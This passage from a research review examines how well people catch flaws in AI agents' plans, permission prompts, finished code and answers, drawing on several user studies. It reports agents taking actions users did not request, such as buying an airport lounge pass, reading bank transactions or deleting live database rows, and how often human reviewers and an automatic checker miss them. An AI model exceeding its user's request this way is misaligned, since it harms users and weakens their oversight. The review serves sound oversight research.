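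The what-if questions gave no such help. Ghosh and colleagues used the same two for every task, but they used separate assumptions questions for each step, written with help from GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that wrote the plans and drafts. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of thinking about assumptions from the benefit of reading a relevant doubt. The distinction may not matter for a product if a model can raise the right doubts about its own plans. But the model would have to do so without knowing where the flaw is, and without raising so many false doubts that users stop reading them.

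Participants in the assumptions group opened more steps than the one required, which suggests they took the exercise seriously. The researchers do not report how many opened the flawed step. If the hints were responsible, those who opened it should have caught the flaw much more often than those who didn't, although that difference might also arise because careful people open more steps and catch more flaws.

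Dropouts may also have skewed the comparison. The researchers assigned participants to the groups in rotation, so the groups should have started equal in size, but 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If the least patient people left, those who remained would have been more careful than average, and the questions would look more effective than they were. The extra work can't be the whole reason people left, though, because 59 people finished in the group given both sets of questions.

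### Which questions people liked

Ghosh and colleagues have little evidence for their conclusion that people found the what-if questions more helpful even though the assumptions questions worked better. In the experiment, people did not rate either type significantly more helpful than the other. The researchers also interviewed 12 other people who had tried both types and the version without questions. Six liked the assumptions questions best, four the what-if questions and one the version without questions.

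The group that answered both sets provides better evidence of a mismatch. They rated the questions as significantly more helpful than either of the other groups did, but they were not significantly more accurate than any other group. Developers in the Waypoint experiment similarly felt that the tool helped them understand the plan better, but they did not score higher on a quiz. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), an exploratory study in which people judged whether computer-generated plans were correct, explanations from the language model helped people judge the plans but barely changed their trust, while refining a plan seemed to raise trust without improving their judgment.

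The interviews show how the questions might work. Only four of the 12 interviewees started with the plan, while five went to the draft first and three used the plan mainly for reference. Both types of question made people go back to the plan, and often to the source text too. One interviewee had skimmed the draft about the app reviews without knowing where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they noticed that one step seemed to rely on information the AI did not have.

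One person said the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process", and another found the assumptions questions "more annoying than helpful". Even so, seven of the 12 considered the version without questions the least useful. The interviews can't show which version helps people catch more flaws, because each person repeated the same two tasks and had already seen the planted flaw by the second round.

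In the experiment, the groups reported similar levels of mental effort and frustration. The researchers do not say how much time the questions added, so readers cannot weigh the extra flaws caught against the extra time.

### From a paid task to everyday approval

The experiment probably made people more careful than they would be at work. Even the control group had to rate the plan twice and write feedback, with a bonus for doing it well, whereas an ordinary approval prompt requires only a click. Three of the five plans were flawed, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious. If flaws were much rarer, people would probably miss a larger share of them, as they do in visual search.

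Other features of the study could have made people less careful. The participants had no stake in the app or the council, and nobody would act on the reports they approved. The flaws were partly matters of judgment. A designer who has to present bad news might defend a plan to lead with the positives, and a museum might welcome a sentence about Anne Frank's diary. People may agree more readily that a plan is flawed if it would delete the wrong database.

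The biggest difference from plan review is that participants saw the plan together with the finished draft, whereas an agent waiting for approval can show only the plan. The draft may have helped people notice the error, because a glowing report is easier to check against angry reviews than a single line in the plan about emphasising positives is. It could also have drawn their attention away from the plan. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which studied how people find errors in an agent's completed steps, participants usually checked the final result first and then looked for the faulty step. A study of plan review would need to collect people's objections before showing them any results.

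GPT-4o is now well out of date, but this matters less than it would in a test of the model, because the researchers told it which type of flaw to add and checked the plans by hand. It still limits what the experiment can show about the flaws people face today, which may be harder to see, since a current model would be much less likely to omit the action items the mayor wanted.

Each type of flaw appeared in only one task, so the experiment also can't show whether people overlook missing steps more often than wrong ones. Accuracy differed significantly between every pair of tasks, but the source texts and subjects also differed. Researchers could separate these effects by showing different groups of people the same plan with a wrong step, a missing step or no flaw.

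## An experiment with editable plans for everyday tasks

The participants who reviewed writing plans with planted errors could only comment on them. In an earlier experiment, He and colleagues let people edit a plan before an agent carried it out, and measured whether the edits helped. Most people who could edit a plan did. But participants trusted flawed plans as readily as sound ones, and their edits made some good plans worse as well as fixing some bad ones.

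He and colleagues presented the study in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model far weaker than today's models, so the study is more useful as evidence about reviewers than about agents.

### Six tasks and four groups

The 248 participants each worked through six requests: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three had flaws, which were the agent's own mistakes and not planted by the researchers. The tasks ran in a simulator, so no real money was involved.

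Some participants could edit the plans, while others had to use them as written. Separately, some supervised the agent as it worked, while others left it alone. This made four groups:

| | Agent worked alone | Participant supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 63 people | 64 people |
| Editable plan | 61 people | 60 people |

Editors could change the steps and open a list of the actions available to the agent. Supervisors could approve each action, send feedback or choose a different action. Nobody could reject a plan outright, so the study has no approval rate. The closest measure is whether each participant said they trusted the plan.

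He and colleagues graded every plan, including the edited ones, on a five-point scale:

1. The plan does not cover the request.
2. It covers the request but breaks the format, for example by putting two actions into one main step.
3. It covers the request, but at least one step calls for the wrong kind of action.
4. It has the right actions, but some details are missing or wrong.
5. It covers everything and includes every necessary detail.

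The calibrated-trust score described earlier treats only a plan graded 5 as worth trusting. Since half of the original plans were flawed, someone who trusted all six without reading them would score 50%.

### The plan that lost a transaction

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan was, in outline:

- **1.** Log in to the account.
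- **2.** Conduct the foreign exchange transactions.
  - **2.1** Buy 10,000 euros.
  - **2.2** Sell 5,000 dollars.

A human assistant could easily follow this plan. But the simulator turned each main step into one action, so the agent logged in, bought the euros and stopped. To get the second transaction carried out, the user had to split the plan at step 2.2 and make the sale a third main step. The tutorial at the start of the study had explained the one-action rule.

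Supervisors could not repair a fixed plan because they could change an action but not add a step. None of the 127 people with a fixed plan completed the task. Among the editors, 10% of those who left the agent alone and 13% of those who supervised it succeeded.

The grades imply a similar repair rate. The original plan had a grade of 2, and the edited versions averaged 2.3 in one group and 2.4 in the other. If everyone who repaired the plan raised its grade to 5 and everyone else left it at 2, about 10% of the first group and 13% of the second repaired it.

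### Hundreds of edits

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 (86%) changed at least one of their six. This is a generous measure, because a single edit was enough to count. The group pressed the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times, an average of almost one press per plan, not counting retyped text.

Each of the three flawed plans needed a different edit. The currency plan needed a split, the credit card plan needed an extra step to look up the full card number, and the TV repair plan needed its last step deleted. If all 121 editors had made exactly these repairs, they would have made 121 edits of each kind. They made 126 splits, which is close to that number, but only about one editor in eight repaired the currency plan. Many of the splits must have been in the wrong place or repeated attempts by the same people.

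### Equal trust in sound and flawed plans

The two groups with fixed plans give the clearest measure of trust, because everyone in them judged the same text. The ranges below are for those two groups, and the last column shows how often the agent succeeded without human involvement.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Grade | Participants who trusted it | Success without human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
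| Currency | Two transactions in one step | 2 | 80–89% | 0% |
| Credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 3 | 79–89% | 78% |
| TV repair | A last step that matched no available action | 3 | 90–97% | 44% |
| Alarms | None | 5 | 94–97% | 95% |
| Flights | None | 5 | 84–87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, people distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones. If distrust counts as an objection, their sensitivity was zero, meaning their answers didn't help identify which plans had flaws. He and colleagues write that users "mistrust" the agent when its plans seem plausible, but they mean that users trust it when they shouldn't.

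Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust better calibrated. Calibrated trust averaged 50% or 51% in all four groups, about the score for trusting everything. The only task with a significant difference was setting alarms, where editors were less well calibrated, probably because some of them made the plan worse and then trusted their own version.

Participants who knew more about language models trusted the agent more, but their trust in its plans was no better calibrated. Those with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had succeeded.

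All three flawed plans were for the tasks that people in a small pilot study had rated as riskiest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a flaw from that of risk. But participants were less likely to trust a plan when they thought the task was risky, so they should have been more inclined to distrust the flawed plans, even if they hadn't found the flaw.

### What editing did to the plans and the results

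Editing improved one flawed plan, left another about the same and made the third worse. It also lowered the average grade of all three sound plans.

| Task | Average grade, fixed → editable | Success with agent alone, fixed → editable | Success with supervision, fixed → editable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% → 10% | 0% → 13% |
| Credit card | 3.0 → 2.9 | 78% → 66% | 72% → 75% |
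| TV repair | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 44% → 36% | 42% → 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 95% → 75% | 89% → 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 98% → 92% | 91% → 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6% → 3% | 23% → 22% |
| Average | 3.8 → 3.6–3.7 | 54% → 47% | 53% → 56% |

All the changes in grade were statistically significant except the one for the credit card plan. Of the changes in success rate, only the gain on the currency task and the loss on the alarm task were significant. The four overall success rates did not differ significantly, so people who both edited the plan and supervised the agent did little or no better than the agent alone (56% versus 54%).

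He et al. do not report how many sound plans people spoiled, but their other figures give a minimum. The agent worked from a plan graded 5 in 717 cases. The groups with fixed plans account for 381 of these, since each of their 127 members had three sound plans. The other 336 came from people who could edit their plans. These people had started with 363 sound plans, so they spoiled at least 27 (7%). The true number is probably nearer 40, because about 14 of the 336 were probably currency plans that people had repaired.

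Many of these false corrections did little harm. People's edits lowered the average grade of the flight plan, but the agent still booked the right flights at least 90% of the time. The edits did more harm in the alarm task. When the agent worked alone, its success rate fell from 95% with the fixed plan to 75% with the editable one. The rate was 94% among editors who had not made the plan worse, so nearly all of the loss came from people's own edits.

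A sound plan that starts at 5 can't improve, so even a few careless edits will lower the average grade. The lower grades for sound plans therefore don't prove that editing generally does more harm than good. The flawed plans are a better test of whether people can improve a plan, because their grades could rise or fall. Of these, only the currency plan improved, and about seven in eight of its editors failed to repair it.

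Supervisors were as active as editors, with 114 of the 124 people who supervised the agent intervening at least once. They chose an action themselves 445 times and sent the agent feedback 254 times. Intervening clearly helped only with the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to pick the first itinerary although the second fitted the request. Reading the plan could not have revealed this mistake, because the plan correctly told the agent to choose an itinerary. Even with plans graded 5, about a third of attempts failed, nearly always because the agent entered a wrong detail or produced an invalid action.

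### Why people can edit often and still miss the flaws

The flaws were difficult to find by comparing the plan with the request. In the TV repair task, the user asked for the reservation number, and the last step of the plan was to send it to them. The agent had no action for sending a message, so it made the repair request a second time. To find the problem, a participant had to open the list of available actions and notice that none fitted the step. Even the developers in the Waypoint interviews often checked only whether the agent had understood them.

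Users could also make a plan worse by trying to simplify it. One participant complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed", and some details did look unnecessary. The alarm plan included the line "Get the alarm setting information", followed by the time and days in brackets. A user who deleted that line to shorten the plan would also delete the time of the alarm. Another might combine "Cancel the Thursday alarm" and "Set the new alarm time" into one step that moves Thursday's alarm to the evening. That would be clearer to a person, but the simulator would perform only one of the two actions. These are only possible explanations, since He and colleagues do not report which edits made the plans worse.

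The experiment also encouraged people to edit. Participants had just completed a tutorial on the editing tools, every plan had edit buttons, and each high-quality plan earned them a bonus. Some may have made changes because they thought the researchers expected them to. A high edit rate in these conditions shows that people were willing to take part, but not that they had found anything wrong with the plans.

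He and colleagues suspect that people trusted the flawed plans because they were clear and plausible. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because nobody saw a clumsy version of the same plan.

Participants may also have decided that looking more closely was not worth the effort. They earned £8.10 an hour, plus a bonus of five pence for a high-quality plan and five pence for a correct result. The full ten pence equalled about 44 seconds of pay, so if finding and fixing a flaw took longer than that, a participant who cared only about money would have done better to move on.

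### More work and less confidence

After the six tasks, participants rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. Editing plans significantly increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Supervising the agent significantly affected how participants rated their effort and performance. The group that did both took longer, and He and colleagues paid them for ten minutes beyond the expected half hour.

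Editors were less confident about the plans than people who had neither edited nor supervised, but their trust was no better calibrated to whether a plan was flawed. One participant found the planning stage very difficult and said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." The participant would have preferred to test a plan, see what went wrong and then revise it, but nobody could return to the plan once the agent had started.

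### How much depends on the simulator

The grades did not reliably predict whether a plan would work. In their appendix, He and colleagues write that the agent could not complete the credit card task without the missing step, yet it succeeded in 78% of fully automatic attempts. The flawless plan for Japan succeeded in only 6%. The study counted participants as miscalibrated if they trusted the credit card plan, which usually worked, and as calibrated if they trusted the Japan plan, which usually failed.

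Judging people's trust by the outcome instead would make little difference to the overall result. In the group with no control over either stage, scoring people's answers by each task's success rate gives about 53%, the same score as someone who trusted every plan would get. The finding that people could not tell good plans from bad ones therefore doesn't depend on the grading scale, but it rests on only six tasks.

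The findings about repair and damage depend more on the simulator. Its rule of one action per step created the flaw in the currency plan and made it easy to ruin a good plan by combining steps. Few current agents work this way, and many instead follow their plans too loosely. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that agents using a common method kept to the structure of their declared plan in only 22% to 45% of attempts. Such an agent might carry out both currency transactions despite the flawed plan, but it might also ignore a good correction.

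The wording of one request may even have led participants to make mistaken corrections. In the flight task, the user mentions an important meeting next Wednesday but asks to fly out and back tomorrow. A thoughtful participant could have changed the date to match the meeting, and the researchers would have given the plan a lower score.

The participants were crowd workers handling invented accounts. They might have checked more carefully if the $12,000 credit card payment had used their own money. On the other hand, few users of a real assistant complete a tutorial on how to correct its plans, or know that researchers are studying their behavior.

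Two choices in the analysis made editing look slightly better than it was. He and colleagues excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans. Only three plans were flawed at the start, so each of these people must have spoiled at least one sound plan. To isolate the effect of supervision, the researchers also left out of that analysis every plan that editing had made worse. This raised average success among editors from 47% to 50% when the agent worked alone and from 56% to 58% with supervision. The higher figures don't measure how well editing works, because they omit its failures. The tables above include the plans that got worse, but not the four excluded people.

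### Follow-ups with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model. Researchers could do so, because the code, data and interfaces are public in He, Demartini and Gadiraju's *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2025 paper "Plan-Then-Execute"* (2025). They could also use the data to find out which edits spoiled the sound plans.

A new version of the experiment would probably have far fewer flawed plans. In a test for *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, three models each wrote plans for the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and 16 more that the software could not read, while the newer GPT-5-mini produced five faulty plans and no unreadable ones. Most faults were in how information passed between steps, and the overall logic was usually sound. The missing card number in the credit card plan is a similar problem.

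As plans improve, users have fewer flawed plans to repair and more sound ones they could spoil. Suppose 10 plans in 100 are flawed, and people repair 12% of the flawed plans, as they did with the currency plan, and spoil 7% of the sound ones. They would repair about one plan and spoil about six. The rates for a current agent could be very different, especially if it questions edits that make no sense, but an experiment still needs plenty of sound plans to measure how often people spoil them.

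People can repair plans much more successfully in better conditions. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, volunteers who repaired plans reached a correct answer in about two thirds of their attempts. They used language models every day, and they could run each step separately and inspect its output. The study had no group that left the plans alone, so we can't tell how many of the correct answers were due to the repairs.

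A plan can be hard to fix even when the user knows it is faulty. The same researchers had a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, act as a user and give feedback on GPT-3.5 Turbo's 51 faulty plans. With feedback on the whole plan, only about 20 of the revised versions led to the right answer. Some of the editors in the earlier experiment may likewise have noticed a fault but failed to fix it.

The spreadsheet study by Kumar and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the finished workbooks were similar with and without the plan mode. But the tasks depended on personal preference, such as making a household budget or choosing a film, and the researchers did not grade the plans. The study therefore can't show whether people still make good plans worse or fail to notice bad ones.

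*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building secure agents, draws on the original experiment to recommend automatic planning with user supervision during execution for many critical systems. The results do not support that arrangement over the others. People who supervised a fixed plan succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 54% for the agent alone and 56% for people who also edited the plan. For the highest-risk cases, the guide adds that an expert should approve the plan before the agent starts. The experiment did not test this, because its participants were not experts and could not refuse a plan.

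## Whether people catch errors in single commands and finished work

Developers who skim a plan often expect to catch its mistakes later, when the agent asks to run a command or when they check the result. In experiments at those two points, people caught between 14% and 60% of the problems. The rate was lowest for permission prompts in a coding task where danger was rare, and highest in a short simulation where more than a third of the agent's actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

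### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

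Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, an automatic checker that blocks actions it classifies as risky. It blocked 937 of them (89%).

| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the checker blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Testers therefore helped least where the checker failed. Requiring approval from both the tester and the checker would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

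Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce such a fall, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve things from the start. They may also have reasonably concluded that the prompts in this study were harmless. Repetition can explain only part of the low catch rate, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session.

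Some testers may have noticed the danger and approved the command anyway, since they were working in an environment set up for the study and none of their own code or data was at risk. Others may not have understood the command. The vendor recorded their decisions but not their reasons. The testers' expertise is also unclear, because Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, while the chart caption quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) calls them developers.

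The article also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands. If they refused 3% of them, the same rate at which Claude Code users reject permission prompts in general, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8. They would have been more than four times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a safe one, which is better than blind clicking. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different people.

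Anthropic used the result to justify making auto mode the default for most of its paid plans, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people review commands badly. The company doesn't list the commands, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how obvious the danger was. Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but pointed out that the checker still missed 11% of the commands.

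Records of real use support the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison also doesn't show how often people catch dangerous actions, because it doesn't count the ones they refused.

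Even an attentive user may be unable to judge a command from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and traced 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run.

### Unrequested actions described in plain language

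People caught far more problems when each prompt described the action in ordinary words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in software, to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

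The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 142 of the 238 unrequested actions (60%) and only about 6% of the necessary ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

The catch rate depends on what counts as an error. Only seven of the 34 let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but 30 let it phone the airport to confirm their flight. Many people would welcome that call even though they hadn't asked for it. Not counting the call as an error raises the catch rate to 68%.

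The study also made unrequested actions easier to catch than they would be in daily life. Such actions were common, participants saw too few prompts to grow tired of them, and they had just answered eight questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. But no real money or messages were at stake, which may have made participants more permissive.

Showing people fewer prompts did not help them catch more unrequested actions. For a second group of 44 people, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten for them to decide, including all seven unrequested ones. Although most of the prompts they saw should have been refused, this group blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, a slightly smaller share than the group that decided on all 18.

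A third group of 35 people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only 40% of unrequested actions. They approved 24 of 56 actions that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

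Yan could not determine why, because the groups differed in several ways and the third group saw only the actions that their own rules had sent back. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. If so, someone who has just answered an agent's questions about a task might also be less critical of the plan that follows.

### Silent defects in finished code

Programmers who check finished code have an advantage over people who approve a command, because they can run the code and see what it does. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well they use it. Each of 36 programmers worked with a coding agent on six short Python tasks:

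- On two tasks, the agent's code was correct.
- On two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the tests supplied with the task.
- On two, it failed those tests, and a comment explained the problem.

The programmers could read, run and edit the code or question the agent. The instructions warned them that the supplied tests covered only basic functions.

People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They noticed it but failed to fix it in another four, so they noticed it in about 45% of tasks overall. The share they fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

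In the easiest case, the agent had to work out what each gym member owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, and a test with a cancelled charge would not. Nine of 12 programmers fixed this defect, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling program that merged two classes when one began exactly when the other ended.

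In most tasks, the programmers did check the code, but many of their checks could not have exposed the defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two successful repairs did not follow this route. The biggest drop was between the number of tasks in which programmers checked at all and the number in which they checked something specific. In 23 tasks, they did only generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, they produced output that showed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

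They were usually confident in the code they handed over. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.9 points more thorough on the one they fixed. This difference may partly be hindsight, since finding a defect can make people feel thorough.

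Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. People who often gave agents long tasks did no better than people who rarely did.

The visible failures were hard to overlook because nobody could move on until the tests passed. They may also have made people more careful for a short time. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. Overall, people did about as well on silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

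Feedback on the programmers' own mistakes may have helped more. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them whether their solutions were right. The share of silent defects the programmers fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of those checks exposed the defect, and they interpreted the evidence better. Some of the gain could have come from practice with the tool.

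The study doesn't report how often people wrongly changed the correct code, so it can't show whether those who caught more defects also made more false corrections. The tasks were short, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to need much checking.

### Wrong answers from a sensible process

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied a different kind of finished work, the answers a web agent gives to questions such as how much an annual museum pass would save. After the sessions with the pizza order and the aquarium passes, they ran two more studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants saw an answer and the agent's trace (the record of what it had done) and judged whether the answer was correct.

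The first of these studies compared three ways of summarising the trace. Participants spotted 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was tested on different questions, so some of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's approach was sensible. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Participants were least likely to catch errors with the flowchart, which looked most like a plan. A reasonable plan can therefore give people false confidence in the result.

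The final study compared the ordinary trace with a new display that added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked the two. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain came entirely from wrongly rejecting fewer correct answers: none of 24 with the new display, compared with two of 24 with the ordinary trace.

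Participants caught wrong answers faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the old display. The green check marks may have contributed, because they appeared beside any requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong.

### How far these rates apply to plans

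Problems were much more common in some experiments than in others. For finished code, the table includes only code that passed the supplied tests. For web answers, it combines results from both displays in the final study.

| What people checked | Share with a problem | Problems caught | Sound items wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands in a coding session | One command per session | 14% | Not reported |
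| Everyday actions, decided one by one | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Finished code | 50% | 39% (fixed) | Not reported |
| Finished answers from a web agent | 50% | 54% | 4% |

People probably reject a larger share of flawed plans than the 14% of dangerous commands that the testers refused. The 5% catch rate after 50 prompts is a particularly poor guide to plans, because a developer may approve dozens of commands while an agent carries out a single plan. Claude Code users also reject 39% of all plans. If they are at least as likely to reject a flawed plan as a sound one, they reject at least 39% of the flawed ones.

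However, some of those users will have objected to something else and left the flaw in place. Refusing a command at a permission prompt, by contrast, stops it from running, whatever the user's reason.

Refusing a command may achieve less than correcting the plan behind it. Someone who refuses a command to delete old bookmarks may soon see another that would delete them in a different way, while correcting the plan could make both commands unnecessary. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach.

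Plans should be easier to judge than commands because they usually describe actions in ordinary language, as the prompts in the simulated day did. But they are also longer, and users can't run them. The programmers who fixed silent defects nearly always did so by checking for a risk specific to the task, often with an example of their own. Someone reviewing a plan has to imagine the example and work out what the agent's code would do with it.

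Some flaws in finished work don't exist yet when the user sees the plan. A plan for the gym's billing program might say only "combine charges, refunds and cancellations into a total for each member". That is correct, and the agent makes the mistake later, when it writes the code. If the plan said "ignore refunds and cancellations", someone who understood billing could object without running anything. How often people catch errors in plans therefore depends partly on how many of the important decisions the plans spell out.

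These results also weaken the case for skimming a plan and relying on later checks. People missed about half of the silent defects and wrong answers, even in studies where checking was their main task. Those who look least closely at plans may not make up for it later. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more freedom in planning were more likely to approve all seven kinds of action without close review, and there was no sign that they compensated with closer review or extra safeguards. However, giving an agent freedom to plan is not quite the same as skimming its plan, and the survey measured habits rather than missed errors.

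## Whether people can tell which plan will work

A person can approve a bad plan because they didn't read it, or because they read it and couldn't tell that it was bad. A log of approvals looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Reading for longer would help someone who skims catch more flaws, but it would do little for someone who already reads every line and lacks the knowledge to judge it, like the developer who shipped a feature in a language they had just learned.

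Most studies so far don't separate how well people judge plans from how closely they read them, because researchers seldom know how closely people read. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating judgment in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They showed people two short plans for the same question, asked which would help more, and then measured which one did.

### Two plans for each question

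The study had 126 participants from university courses and online forums. It used 300 questions, half of them maths word problems and half trivia. The trivia questions required finding several facts in order. For example, one asked how many stars are on the national flag of the "Wrecking Ball" singer's spouse. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, wrote the plans, which averaged about three steps and did not reveal any answers. One plan for the flag question was to find the singer, then the spouse, then the country, then the number of stars.

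Participants chose which of two plans they expected to help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. Planorama, the software built for the study, then picked one of the two at random, regardless of their choice, and showed it one step at a time. They had three minutes per question, with a calculator for maths and a web search for trivia. The study collected 5,584 choices between plans and 4,388 attempts to follow one. A third of the participants followed plans without choosing first and did about as well, so making the choice doesn't seem to have affected the results.

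Participants probably read the plans. The researchers included comparisons in which one plan was clearly wrong, and excluded the seven people who failed these or other attention checks. The remaining participants' choices matched GPT-4o's choices between the same plans on about 68% of questions, so they weren't random. But participants had little reason to think hard, because their choices didn't affect which plan they got.

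### Separating the plan from the person using it

Different people tested the two plans for each question, because anyone who tried both would know the answer the second time. One plan may therefore have led to more correct answers only because better problem-solvers tested it.

Balepur and colleagues dealt with this using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each person's skill from all the questions they attempted, and the difficulty of each combination of question and plan from who succeeded with it. In its simplest form,

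chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − skill))

Suppose 73% of people with a skill of 1 answer a question correctly when given one plan, and 50% of people with a skill of 0 answer it correctly when given another. Both results imply a difficulty of 0, so the plans count as equally helpful despite the gap in success. Because the question is the same, any difference in difficulty would have to come from the plans.

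The full model also accounts for how quickly people reached correct answers, and allows success to depend more on skill for some plans than for others. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they used plain accuracy or speed instead.

### Little better than a coin toss

The table gives the share of questions on which each method picked the plan that helped people more, counting ties as half. AI companies use reward models to score answers during training, mostly based on what people have preferred in the past.

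| Method of choosing between the two plans | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' preferences | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's prediction of which would help a person more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51–60% | 51–53% |
| Which plan helped a GPT-4o agent more | 57.3% | 62.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%, and none of these methods reached 63%. Most participants preferred the less helpful plan on 129 of the 300 questions. Together with the percentages, this implies that most preferred the more helpful plan on 152 questions and that the other 19 were ties. The difference between 152 and 129 is small enough to be due to chance.

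Part of the problem is that the measure of helpfulness is noisy, because only eight or nine people on average tried each plan. If one plan would lead 80% of people to the right answer and the other 60%, the worse plan would appear more helpful about one time in five, so even a perfect judge would score only about 80%. But someone who picked the better plan four times out of five would still score about 68%, well above the participants' 54%. If most pairs of plans were closer than that, noise would lower a skilled judge's score further.

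Planorama also found little sign that people chose plans that suited them personally, even if those plans didn't help others. It assigned plans at random, so some people had to use the plan they had rejected. They were about as accurate and as fast as people who got the plan they wanted.

The task was also harder in one respect than spotting a flawed plan. The researchers had checked the plans by hand, so most pairs offered two workable routes, and failing to pick the better one doesn't mean that people would accept a plan that couldn't work. On at least one maths question, though, every participant chose a tidy plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended by rounding the result unnecessarily.

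### What made a plan popular

People preferred shorter plans for both trivia and maths questions. For trivia, they also preferred plans that reused more of the question's words. For maths, they also preferred plans with a repetitive vocabulary, perhaps because repeating a word like "calculate" makes a plan look orderly.

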